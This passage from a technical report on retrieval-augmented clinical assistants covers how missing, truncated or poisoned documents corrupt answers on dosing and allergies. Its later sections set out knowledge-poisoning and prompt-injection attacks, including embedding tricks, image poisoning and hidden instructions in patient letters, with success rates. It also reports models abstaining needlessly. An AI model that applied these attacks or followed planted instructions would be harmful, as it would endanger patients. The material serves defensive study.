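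VA OIG recommended evaluating the queue, and in February 2023 it closed that recommendation as implemented. The VA now says it monitors order queues more closely, according to MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026).

### Deciding whether to release

A named person, such as the pharmacist responsible for the dosing guidelines, should approve or refuse each release. One failure against a strict limit is enough to hold the release, however good the overall percentage is. If the hospital releases a store with a gap, it should name the missing material beside every answer the gap might affect and set a date for filling the gap.

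| Finding | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Every listed document is searchable, all hashes match and every test question retrieves its source | Pass | Switch searches to the new index |
| Under 1% of background articles are missing, and no subject is empty | Release with a stated gap | List the missing articles and retry them |
| A patient's imaging reports have not arrived | Release with a stated gap | Name the missing source beside the answer |
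| A patient's allergy list fails to load | Hold answers about drugs | Show the rest of the record and tell the doctor to check allergies in the records system |
| A dosing document is missing, outdated or truncated | Hold | Keep the old index and add urgent safety warnings to it individually |
| All counts match, but a dosing question retrieves the wrong document | Hold | Check the embeddings and the ranking |
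| The source cannot supply a list for comparison | Hold dosing content; release background reading with a stated gap | Obtain a list from another system or the publisher |

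## How missing and damaged documents change answers

If the invented hospital had started using its store without the 100 kidney documents, the system would still usually have answered clinicians' questions about kidney dosing. Its answers would have depended on what the search returned in place of the missing guideline.

### The kidney question without its guideline

Suppose the missing guideline covers one anticoagulant. It recommends 20 mg a day for patients with normal kidney function, 10 mg for those with reduced function, and avoiding the drug in kidney failure. If a clinician asks what dose to give a patient in kidney failure, the correct answer is to choose another drug. Without the complete, current guideline, the system could respond in several other ways.

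| What the search returns | Likely answer | What the clinician might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer, or it gives a dose from memory | A refusal is obvious; a dose from memory may have no source, or an invented one |
| A general guideline on the same drug | 20 mg | The source is genuine, but its title does not mention kidneys |
| Version 3 of the kidney guideline | The old advice, for example 10 mg | The version number or date, if the system displays it |
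| The guideline's doses without the instruction to avoid the drug | 10 mg, the lowest dose listed | Nothing, unless the clinician opens the original |
| Passages on the drug that do not mention kidneys | "No dose adjustment is needed" | None of the cited passages contains this statement |

A plain top-k search rarely returns nothing. An empty result is likely only if a filter for one patient or subject leaves no candidates, or if no chunk reaches a minimum score. In the hospital's case, the search would most likely return the general guideline. The answer would then wrongly apply an accurate guideline to a patient it does not cover, with a genuine citation beside it.

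An old version is harder to spot because the citation names the right society and guideline. The index can contain an old version if the software fails to load version 4 but leaves version 3 in place. A check that looks only for the title would miss the problem.

The fourth outcome can result from a parsing error, a bad split or an indexer that cuts off the end of a file. The remaining text is accurate and reads as if it were complete. In one experiment, researchers deliberately removed the warnings from sham guidelines, leaving text much like that of a truncated document.

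### When a missing record becomes a negative finding

The last outcome in the table turns a lack of information into a statement of fact, an error that is especially dangerous in patient records. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to summarise a patient's record before prescribing penicillin, and the request for the allergy list times out. The developer wrote the program to substitute an empty list so that one failure would not block the whole summary. The model then receives a prompt with nothing under the heading "Allergies", and it may write "no known allergies" even though nobody recorded that about this patient.

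If the doctor signs the summary, the false statement becomes part of the record. Even software that accepts "no known allergies" only when the record contains those words would then accept it.

To prevent this, the program has to distinguish four situations:

- The record lists allergies, and the summary should repeat them.
- A clinician has recorded that the patient has no known allergies. The summary can report this, with the date.
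- The request succeeded, but the record has no entry about allergies. The summary should describe them as "not recorded", because perhaps nobody asked the patient.
- The request failed, and the summary should describe allergy information as "unavailable".

In FHIR, a search that finds nothing returns a success code and an empty result, while a failed search returns an error. A record can also contain an explicit entry for "no known allergy". A program can tell these three cases apart unless a converter reduces them all to an empty list.

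Other gaps can produce the same error. If the patient's kidney test result is missing, the model may treat the kidneys as normal and recommend the ordinary dose. At Saint-Luc, a summary without pathology results could have suggested that a patient had never had a biopsy. If drug-interaction documents fail to load into a reference store, the model could answer that two drugs have no known interaction.

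### How small losses add up

Many clinical questions need more than one document. The kidney question might need the dosing guideline, the drug's official label and a hospital protocol on alternative drugs. If each document is present with a probability of 0.97, and the losses are independent, the chance that all three are present is

$$0.97^3\approx0.91$$

If 3% of the documents are lost at random, 9% of questions that need three documents will be missing at least one of them. For questions that need ten documents, the figure is 26%.

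Documents are seldom lost independently, because they pass through ingestion in groups. A whole batch may fail, a publisher's website may be offline, a parser may mishandle every scanned file, or a length limit may cut every long handbook short. Suppose the hospital loses three whole batches out of 100, clinicians ask equally often about each batch's subject, and each question needs three documents from the same batch. The store then has all the documents needed for 97% of questions, which is better than the 91% under independent losses, but it has none of those needed for questions on the three lost subjects.

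The chance of losing all three documents for a question rises from about 1 in 37,000 to 3 in 100. This matters because one remaining document can limit the damage when another is missing. If only the guideline were missing, the drug's label might still include a warning against use in kidney failure. If the label and the protocol are missing too, the search can return only more general material.

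Averages also don't show how unevenly clinicians ask questions. The lost kidney batch is only 1% of the store, but if half of a kidney clinic's questions concern dosing, the loss affects all of those. An overall accuracy score has the same weakness. Suppose kidney dosing questions make up 1% of a test, and the system answers 20% of them and 90% of the others correctly. Its overall score is 89.3%, compared with 90% for a complete store, and most people would dismiss that difference as chance.

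### How models respond to insufficient evidence

Whether a gap causes harm depends partly on whether the model detects it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early study mostly by Google researchers, separated questions that the retrieved text could answer from questions that it could not. The study counted text as sufficient if it contained enough information for a definite, plausible answer, even a false one, so a passage with a wrong dose would count. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition, it agreed with human judgements on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

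The researchers then tested four models on about 1,450 general questions. Retrieval made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this fall is desirable, because retrieval is meant to make more questions answerable. However, the models also gave many wrong answers when the retrieved text was insufficient.

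When the text was insufficient, the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. Some answers came from training, some combined a fact from the passage with one from training, and a few yes-or-no questions were easy to guess. These correct answers can help a clinician, but they are also a problem because they look the same as the wrong ones and encourage trust in a system that has lost its evidence.

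All these models are now old, and the questions were not medical. The test covered only question answering, so it does not show how often summaries contain errors such as a false "no known allergies".

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found a more reassuring result for missing evidence. He tested three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on general questions, each with five passages. He told the models to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. In one version, he removed every passage that contained the answer and kept closely related ones. In another, he altered one passage to support a wrong answer.

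Each model attempted at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but the models attempted an average of 41.6% when given the misleading passage. This suggests that attempts depended on whether the passages contained an answer, not on whether that answer was right.

The two studies' results on missing evidence may differ because the researchers gave the models different instructions. Setiawan told the models to use only the passages and required them to mark every reply as "answer" or "abstain". Joren and colleagues used a simpler prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. A hospital could easily adopt the stricter instructions, but they do not solve the problem of evidence that is only partly missing.

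### Evidence that is relevant but too general

In *CLADE* ("category-level answering from deficient evidence"), Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) tested what happens when a passage is true and relevant but not specific enough. They wrote 856 multiple-choice questions about which diseases a drug treats or should not be used in, and gave each model a page about the drug. Some pages named the exact disease, some named only a broader category, and some mentioned neither. One of the six options was "Not enough information to tell".

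For example, a database listed the antibiotic moxifloxacin as a treatment for *Klebsiella* pneumonia, but the page mentioned only pneumonia. All five models in the study chose a specific bacterial pneumonia instead of abstaining.

The main analysis covered 481 questions with similarly difficult wrong options. The table shows how often three models abstained and, when they answered, how often they were right.

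| Model | Abstained: neither mentioned | Abstained: category only | Correct answers: exact disease named | Correct answers: category only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 95.0% | 59.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 83.7% | 45.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 90.6% | 53.3% |

The groups contained different questions, so the researchers also compared each question with and without its page. Pages that mentioned neither the disease nor its category raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points, while pages that named only the category raised it by 14.7. The difference averaged 13.8 points, but it was about 20 points for OLMo and Granite and only 1.1 for Qwen2.5 7B, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

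A second experiment is closer to what happens when ingestion damages a document. The researchers took 130 pages that named the disease and made two versions of each, one with every sentence that mentioned the disease deleted and one with its name replaced by the broader category. Losing only the name was more harmful than losing the whole sentence, because the models abstained 17.4 points less often and gave wrong answers 5.1 points more often.

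The general anticoagulant guideline is like a page that names only the category, because it covers the right drug but not the right patients. The comparison is imperfect, since the study included no dosing questions. The multiple-choice format may also have encouraged guessing. When the researchers asked 120 questions without options, no model named the exact disease from a category-only page, and 17.5% to 45% of the answers gave just the category. A vague answer is fairly harmless for a diagnosis, but the general answer to a dosing question is the ordinary dose, which is wrong for the kidney patient.

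A larger model did not help much. Qwen2.5 14B answered correctly 58.4% of the time from category-only pages, about the same as the 7B version. Filtering out uncertain answers would not have worked well either, because the 7B to 14B models gave their wrong choices an average probability of 0.77 to 0.99. The researchers did not test the much larger commercial models that a hospital might use.

Sometimes the question itself leaves out necessary information. A clinician may ask for a dose without mentioning the patient's kidney function, and the system should ask for it. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 general questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.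 The models did worst on questions that left out necessary context, abstaining on 27.7% of them without search and 22.0% with it.

### Medical answers with absent or overlooked evidence

An expert evaluation by Kim and colleagues shows how gaps affect complete medical answers. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements on 800 answers to 200 questions. Half the questions came from patients and half resembled those in the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every question with and without retrieval. For each question, the researchers had a list of facts that a good answer must include, 1,925 in all. The 16 retrieved passages supported only a third of these facts.

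The researchers sorted the facts by what had happened to the evidence, then measured how many of them each model's answers included.

| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o, without and with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2%, 71.7% | 50.5%, 56.9% |
| Retrieved but overlooked | 65.3%, 60.6% | 57.2%, 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2%, 62.1% | 51.3%, 44.8% |

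When the evidence was absent, Llama included 6.5 points fewer of the necessary facts than it did without retrieval. The other passages apparently led it to omit facts it would otherwise have included. GPT-4o lost only 2.1 points in the same situation. Its largest drop, 4.7 points, came when the evidence was present but GPT-4o did not cite it, so complete ingestion would fix only part of the problem.

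The researchers grouped the facts after the models had answered, so the groups may differ in other ways. For instance, evidence for simple facts may be easier for models to cite. The evidence was also missing because of limits in the search and the collection, not because documents failed to load. But the model receives the same passages whatever the reason for the gap, so the results are also relevant to failed loads.

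Citations did not reliably show what the store contained. About 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's were not among the retrieved passages. The researchers searched online for these extra references and could not confirm 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's. A program can catch references to documents that were not retrieved by checking each citation against the search results, but a citation to a real but wrong guideline is harder to catch.

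### Lost content compared with false content

In October 2026, Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, published a test that allows a comparison between having no documents and having false ones. They started with 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models that covers 57 academic subjects. A model turned each question and its correct answer into a short reference article. It then damaged each article in four ways, at three levels of severity:

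- Factual corruption replaces the correct answer with a wrong one.
- A numeric typo changes a number, for example from 100 to 10, but keeps the letter of the correct option.
- Relevance poisoning adds two or three sentences of off-topic text and leaves the correct answer in place.
- Contradiction keeps the correct answer but adds a statement that another one is right.

Together with the clean versions, these made a single store of 182,546 documents. The researchers put each of 700 questions to five models under 15 conditions, for a total of 52,500 evaluations. The conditions were the 12 combinations of damage and severity, clean documents only, no retrieval, and a search of the whole mixed store. The system retrieved five documents at a time, and the prompt did not warn the models about errors.

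The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three levels of severity.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean documents | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
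| Numeric typo | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Mixed store | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

Llama, the 8B model, gained the most from clean documents. It answered 42.3% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 98.6% with clean documents. With factually corrupted documents, its accuracy fell to 27.2%, little better than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

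All five models did worse with falsified documents than with none. Without documents, a model can still use what it learned in training, but a falsified document supplies a specific wrong answer, which the models often repeated even when they would have been right without it. The drop was 53 points for Qwen3-32B but only 4 for Claude Opus 4.6, although Qwen scored higher without retrieval. A model's score on a medical exam is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will perform with a damaged store.

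This result does not mean that hospitals can worry less about missing documents, because the models may have seen many of the MMLU questions during training, which would raise their scores without retrieval. No model will have learned a patient's latest potassium result during training, and few will have learned a hospital's own protocols, so a model's memory is almost no help when those documents are missing.

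The test also omits the hospital's most likely fault, because none of its 15 conditions deletes one document and lets the search return similar ones. The "no retrieval" condition removes every document, while losing the kidney batch leaves thousands of others, including the general guideline that gives the wrong dose for this patient. The models could not earn credit for abstaining either, because the scoring program looked only for a letter from A to D.

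The way the researchers built the documents also limits what the other results can show. Each clean article states the letter of the correct option, which helps explain the near-perfect scores. Real guidelines do not give exam answers this way. The letter also makes the numeric typos look less harmful than they would be in practice. If an article says the answer is option C but misprints 100 mg as 10 mg, the model can still choose C and score a point, but a clinician who asked for the dose would be told 10 mg.

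Testing a model with contradictory documents resembles using a store that holds both version 3 and version 4 of a guideline. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% with moderate contradictions and about 56% with either subtle or obvious ones, so milder contradictions were not always safer. A model wrote the contradictions and no human checked their severity levels, so this pattern may come from the way the text was written.

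The fairly good scores for the mixed store also need careful interpretation. About 79% of the documents retrieved from it were damaged, but three of the four kinds of damage leave the correct answer somewhere in the text. A system at a hospital whose only copy of a guideline is false would have scores closer to those in the factual-corruption row.

### The cost of refusing too often

A system that abstains whenever the evidence looks weak will also refuse many questions it could have answered. Setiawan tested a check that asks the model the same question with and without the passages, and abstains if the model is confident in its own answer and the two answers differ. This cut the answer rate on misleading passages from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also cut the rate when all the passages were sound, from 79.3% to 33.4%. A second check used a separate model to look for contradictions between the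 passages and the model's own answer. It cut the answer rate on misleading passages almost as much, to 14.0%, and kept the rate on sound passages at 54.7%. Setiawan presents both checks as experiments and does not recommend them for use.

Rayeed and colleagues told the models not to answer when the page named only a broad category, and this instruction had a smaller downside. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on those pages, but it also rose by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease, where correct answers fell by 6.3 points.

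If gaps are rare, even an accurate check for them will mostly refuse questions unnecessarily. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 questions lack a necessary document. A check that refuses 90% of those and wrongly refuses 10% of the rest will refuse 27 questions correctly and 97 unnecessarily. Almost four in five refusals would be mistakes, and clinicians would probably learn to rephrase their questions until they got an answer.

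Joren and colleagues suggest a more adjustable method, which combines a judgement of whether the retrieved text is sufficient with the model's own confidence, and abstains when the combined score falls below a chosen threshold. The largest gain in the share of given answers that were correct ranged from 2% to 10%, depending on the model. A hospital could set a high threshold for questions about doses and a lower one for background questions.

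### Abstaining, using memory or naming the gap

A model that answers from memory, and labels the answer as such, avoids some refusals. Answering from memory can also improve exam results. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Retrieval to Generation*, built a system that identifies what the retrieved documents lack and has a model write background text to fill the gap. On five sets of medical questions, it was on average 12.5% more accurate than a standard medical retrieval system. The researchers warn that text written from memory can be false and that a model may rely on it too heavily.

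This approach suits questions such as how the kidneys clear a drug, where a slightly dated answer does little harm, but not questions about doses, because the model's memory may be out of date. The label should also be next to each statement it applies to, because a note at the bottom of the page would not show which dose came from the hospital's guideline and which from the model.

The third option is to name the unavailable source. For the kidney question, the system could reply that the hospital's guidelines on dosing in kidney disease are unavailable, that the general guideline does not cover kidney failure, and that the clinician should ask a pharmacist. This is more useful than a refusal with no explanation because it tells the clinician what to look for elsewhere.

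Naming the gap also avoids much of the guesswork that makes refusals unreliable. The manifest and the queue of failed documents already show that something is missing, so the model does not have to infer it from a few passages. The software can put a notice in the model's prompt whenever a question concerns an affected subject. In search experiments by Xie and colleagues, models abstained more often when the results contained negative evidence, meaning text indicating that a question has no answer. The experiments did not test notices about missing documents, so a hospital would have to check that its model follows them.

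The software can report only the gaps it has detected. If a parser dropped the instruction to avoid the drug, the manifest would still show the guideline as complete and the software would give no notice. The model still needs an instruction to abstain when the passages do not cover the patient, though this will catch only some of these cases.

For questions about doses and contraindications, the safest response is to abstain and name the missing source. The system should not offer the general dose instead, even with a warning, because a clinician in a hurry may read only the number. For background questions, it is reasonable to answer from what the model learned in training, if the answer is labelled that way. In a patient summary, the notice about a missing source should appear where the missing information would have been. For example, "Allergy information unavailable" belongs under the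 allergy heading, where a doctor will look before prescribing.

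## How poisoned documents change answers

A poisoned document that entered the store through the normal route can pass every completeness check and still change the system's answers.

Suppose an attacker wants the invented hospital's system to recommend 10 mg of the anticoagulant in kidney failure, although the real guideline is to avoid the drug. The attacker first has to get a false document into the store. When a clinician asks about the drug, the search then has to return a chunk of that document, and the model has to rely on that chunk despite the real guideline and what it learned in training.

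### The two conditions for a successful attack

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and describes its attack as the first to corrupt the knowledge store of a RAG system. The questions used were general, not medical. In one example, the attacker wanted the system to name Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, as the head of OpenAI.

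The researchers used three public question sets, each with its own store of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. They picked 100 questions from each set. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and added five false texts to the store. The simulated attacker could not read the store or query the system's model, and in the harder version also knew nothing about the search model. Even so, a system using Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three sets. Without the attack, it had answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

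The size of the store gave little protection, because a search passes on only the few texts closest to the query. A false text on the subject of the query can be among them even if the store holds millions of genuine texts on other subjects.

The researchers also tested false texts that met only one of the conditions. The table shows the results for Natural Questions, a question set whose store was built from Wikipedia. The system retrieved five texts per question, so the middle column also shows the share of the model's evidence that was false.

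| Text added to the store | Retrieved texts that were false | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the question but makes no false claim | 100% | 3% |
| Built to steer the model, without regard to the search | 0% | 2% |
| A plausible false passage, not adapted to the search | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the wrong answer | 73% | 62% |
| Meets both conditions | 96% | 97% |

The attack in the third row matters most to a hospital because it requires no technical skill beyond writing a convincing passage. On HotpotQA, another of the question sets, such passages made up 99% of the retrieved texts and produced the wrong answer every time. A hoax or an honest mistake could therefore do the same harm as an attack if it covers the subject of the question and few genuine texts are retrieved alongside it.

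The two conditions multiply:

$$P(\text{wrong answer})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{believed, if retrieved})$$

If a search returns the false passage for 30% of the relevant questions, and the model follows it in half of those cases, the attack changes 15% of the answers. Halving either of the first two rates halves the share of answers changed, so a hospital can start with whichever is easier to reduce.

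The success rates in *PoisonedRAG* are probably higher than a hospital would see, because the false texts filled nearly all five places and left the model almost no genuine text to compare them with. The models it tested are also old. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one false text per question. It reports that this attack still changed answers and did better than earlier ones, again on general questions.

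### Why a medical search returns false passages

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, tested the retrieval condition in medicine. Xian and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They combined:

- three stores: medical textbooks (about 126,000 passages), the clinical reference StatPearls (about 301,000) and a sample of PubMed (about 2 million);
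- three search models, one of them trained on biomedical text;
- five sets of medical questions, from exams and research papers;
- five kinds of planted content, including invented personal data, invented diagnoses and passages about unrelated subjects.

This gave 225 combinations. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the poisoned document was among the top two results for its question. The success rate ranged from 58% to 100%. It was at least 95% for every combination that used MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, and about 60% for one set of biomedical research questions with a general search model.

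The attack works because a document can stay close to a question while carrying other content. Suppose part of a document closely matches a question whose embedding is *q*, and the rest concerns something else. The researchers found that the rest mostly moves the document's embedding at right angles to *q*. If *v* is that movement, then

$$q\cdot(q+v)=q\cdot q+q\cdot v\approx q\cdot q$$

because the product of two arrows at right angles is zero. The search model therefore scores the document almost as highly as it would score the question itself.

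In the earlier example about beta blockers, the question was (2, 2, 1). Adding (0.5, −1, 1), which is at right angles to it, gives a poisoned document at (2.5, 1, 2). The addition makes the arrow longer, so its cosine similarity to the question falls a little, from 1 to 9 ÷ (3 × 3.35), or about 0.89. The genuine chunk on asthma, at 0.96, still ranks first, but the poisoned document pushes the heart-failure chunk out of the top two.

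Genuine passages are usually much further from the question than in that example. With one general search model, the angle between a question and the textbook passages retrieved for it was about 70°, a cosine of 0.34. With the biomedical model, the angle was between 41° and 53°, a cosine of 0.75 to 0.60. Genuine guidelines are written to inform readers, not to resemble questions, so a false document that resembles the question more closely can rank above them.

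Success rates were similar across the three stores, which again suggests that a large store does not protect against poisoning. However, many of the figures for StatPearls and PubMed are identical to two decimal places, which is surprising for stores of such different sizes. This comparison therefore needs independent confirmation.

The study measured only retrieval, so a 95% success rate means that the false document reached the model 95% of the time, not that 95% of the answers were wrong. Much of the planted content had nothing to do with the question, and a model might have ignored it.

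### Stores of scans and reports

Some systems retrieve images as well as text. When a radiologist submits a chest X-ray, the system finds similar X-rays in its store and gives the model their reports. An attacker can pair a false report with an image that the search is likely to return.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built such an attack, M3Att, that works without the attacker knowing the questions. It exploits the similarity of medical images. Every chest X-ray shows ribs, lungs and a heart in roughly the same places, so the embeddings lie close together. At first this makes the attack harder, because a false entry has to compete with many genuine scans that are almost as close to the new scan.

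But the embeddings also form a limited number of groups, which reflect the angle of the X-ray or the pattern of disease. An image near the middle of a group is close to many future scans, so an attacker who knows roughly what the collection looks like doesn't need to know which patient will arrive next. The attacker can move an image towards the middle of a group with changes too small for a person to notice. In one example, altering an image raised the share of searches that returned it among the top five from 0.01% to 5%.

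The false reports also had to be believable. The researchers note that models often correct or reject obvious medical errors. They therefore changed judgments on which doctors can reasonably disagree, such as how severe a finding is, which of two similar diseases it suggests and how soon the patient needs another scan. A reviewer checking for factual errors could easily miss these changes, because each statement would be reasonable for some other patient.

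Poisoned entries made up less than 1% of each store. The researchers tested five models on chest X-rays and tissue samples and reported an average loss of 8.78% compared with clean retrieval. The table gives some results for GPT-5, averaged over two search models. Scores are adjusted so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means every answer was correct.

| Task | Clean store | Poisoned store | Only cases where the search returned a false entry |
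|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, IU-Xray | 93.9 | 92.8 | 87.4 |
| Yes-or-no questions, MIMIC-CXR | 73.2 | 65.1 | 50.0 |
| Multiple choice, IU-Xray | 94.2 | 88.0 | 76.3 |
| Multiple choice, MIMIC-CXR | 81.2 | 71.3 | 44.4 |
| Tissue type in bowel cancer | 92.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 |

IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR are public collections of chest X-rays with reports. The last column isolates the belief condition, and its losses are far larger than the overall losses. On multiple-choice questions from MIMIC-CXR, the score fell by 9.9 points overall but by 36.8 points where the false entry was retrieved. If the questions with and without a retrieved false entry were otherwise alike, the search returned a false entry for about 27% of all the questions.

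These systems retrieved only one image and report at a time, so a model that received a false entry received no genuine one with it. Retrieving several would dilute the false report but also make it more likely to be retrieved.

Zuo and colleagues used much higher poisoning rates in MedThreatRAG, the attack they simulated through a store's periodic updates. They added false reports, synthetic X-rays and pairs in which the image and report contradict each other. The table shows the accuracy of two models when all the methods were combined.

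| Model and collection | No retrieval | Clean store | 15% poisoned | 35% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, IU-Xray | 75.5% | 86.7% | 77.2% | 71.2% |
| LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | 75.8% | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.8% |
| Qwen-VL, IU-Xray | 71.7% | 82.9% | 75.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR | 72.0% | 86.0% | 78.6% | 68.7% |

Retrieval still helped slightly with 15% poisoning, but with 35%, all four results were worse than with no retrieval. False text did more damage than false images. On IU-Xray, LLaVA-Med's accuracy fell to 74.6% with 35% text-only poisoning and to 79.0% with 35% image-only poisoning.

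A hospital should notice poisoning on this scale, since 35% of a 10,000-document store is 3,500 false documents. The paper's conclusion refers to the effect of a single false entry, but its accuracy figures are only for 15% and 35%. M3Att is more worrying because it did measurable harm with less than 1% false entries. The two tests used different models and scores, so their losses are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that the position of false entries matters more than their number.

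### Choosing between a real and a false guideline

In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recognise a false guideline when the real one was beside it. They wrote 500 cases from emergency and hospital care, each with a question that a published guideline could answer. For each case they prepared a genuine guideline excerpt and a sham copy with one harmful or misleading change. Twenty-one models were given the case and both excerpts, and had to choose the more trustworthy excerpt.

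The models chose the sham in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions. The share of correct choices ranged from 44% for Mixtral-8×7B to 78.2% for DeepSeek Reasoner. Failure rates depended heavily on the type of change.

| Change in the sham excerpt | Sham chosen |
|---|---|
| Drug warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information removed | 54.9% |
| Contraindication removed | 54.9% |
| Dose changed | 54.2% |
| Wrong patient group | 49.9% |
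| False endorsement added | 47.4% |
| Recommendation reversed | 44.2% |
| Instruction to the model added | 43.8% |
| Invented citation added | 39.3% |
| Marked as an outdated version | 11.9% |

The order of the rows is more reliable than the exact percentages. The counts behind the percentages add up to 12,002 decisions and 5,616 failures, but the paper's totals are 10,500 and 4,266.

The most dangerous changes were the hardest to detect. A model can notice a missing warning only by comparing the two texts or recalling the warning from training, so models would probably also handle an accidentally truncated guideline badly. Models usually avoided the outdated version, which had a visible label. This supports keeping the version and status on every chunk, although an attacker is unlikely to label a false document as outdated.

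The order of the excerpts had an even larger effect. Models chose correctly 82.3% of the time when the genuine excerpt came first, but only 36.7% when the sham did. A rough calculation shows how little the content mattered. Let *d* be the chance that a model recognises the sham, and *f* the chance that it takes the first excerpt when it does not. Then

$$d+(1-d)f=0.823 \qquad d+(1-d)(1-f)=0.367$$

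Adding the two equations gives 1 + *d* = 1.19, so *d* is 0.19. On this simple account, the models detected the sham in about one in five decisions and chose the first excerpt in 78% of the rest.

The models' explanations are consistent with this. In 67.2% of the wrong choices, the model described the excerpts as equivalent. In another 17.6%, it gave the order of the excerpts as its reason, for example that one had been returned first. In 8.5%, it noted that neither excerpt properly answered the question but picked one anyway.

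In a retrieval system, the highest-ranked passage often comes first in the prompt. If the same preference applies in retrieval, a false document that ranks above the genuine one benefits both from reaching the model and from appearing in the favoured position. This is an inference, because the study did not include a search. The models also had to choose one excerpt, whereas a clinical assistant can use both or point out that they disagree. The study is a preprint, and many of its 21 models were small. Still, DeepSeek Reasoner got fewer than half its decisions right when the sham excerpt lacked a warning or had a changed dose.

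### A false passage with nothing to contradict it

Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026), in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, studied what happens when a model receives a false passage and no genuine one. Their benchmark, Med-Adv, has 2,400 poisoned passages for medical exam questions. A model wrote each passage to support a particular wrong answer, and the researchers kept a passage only if at least two of three model-based judges rated it subtle but wrong. Each passage presents outdated advice, confuses two similar diseases, reverses a contraindication or selectively supports the wrong option.

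In systems that used the evidence without special precautions, accuracy fell from 85.7% without the poisoned passages to 33.3% with them. In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 86.4% without evidence and 54.7% with a poisoned passage. Its prompt warned that the evidence might be outdated or unsafe. The warning may partly explain the smaller drop, but the researchers don't describe the first systems in enough detail to separate its effect from differences between models.

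A model could avoid the loss by ignoring all retrieved text, but it would then also miss the benefit of genuine evidence. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from research papers, genuine evidence raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 48.1% to 69.7%.

An independent reviewer with medical training checked 112 of the poisoned evidence passages and rated 97.3% as fully plausible and 65.2% as hard to spot. Reversed contraindications were hard to spot in 92.9% of cases, while outdated guidelines were never hard to spot. Similarly, models given sham guidelines usually recognised an outdated version but often accepted one with a missing contraindication. A person reviewing documents for the store may therefore miss some of the same changes as the model.

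The reviewer also found that a few passages in the wider benchmark supported the correct answer, so its results would slightly understate the effect of successful poison. A larger limitation is that these are exam questions with fixed options. Each passage is meant to support one of the wrong options, whereas a real attacker would have to guess what the clinician was considering.

### False text in patient records

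Attacks on patient records may not need to influence a similarity search. ChatEHR does not rank passages, so a forged letter in the selected part of a record will reach the model. At Saint-Luc, the assistant takes the latest outside documents, so a recent date may be enough to get a forged one included. In systems like these, whether a forged document is retrieved depends mostly on filing it under the right patient.

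The belief condition may also be easier to meet when the false claim is about a particular patient. A model may have learned in training that a drug is unsafe in kidney failure, which makes it less likely to accept a guideline that contradicts this, but it has not learned whether a particular patient has had a stroke. Omar and colleagues cite their earlier work on this problem, in which models accepted and elaborated on invented clinical details in 50% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. Those details were already in the prompt, so the test did not involve retrieval.

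A document can also contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as an instruction instead of treating as data. A letter might contain no false medical claims but include a line instructing the model to disregard the patient's allergy list. A pharmacist checking the medical content would find nothing wrong, particularly if the line was invisible on the page.

In the sham-guideline test, models chose the excerpt with an added instruction 43.8% of the time. Some described the instruction as a standard procedure, which suggests they took its official tone as a sign of quality. The test did not measure whether the models then carried out the instruction. Zou and colleagues tested the whole process on general questions. Instructions planted in the store produced the attacker's answer 62%, 93% and 71% of the time in the three question sets. On two of the sets, many of the planted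 texts were not retrieved, which limited their effect.

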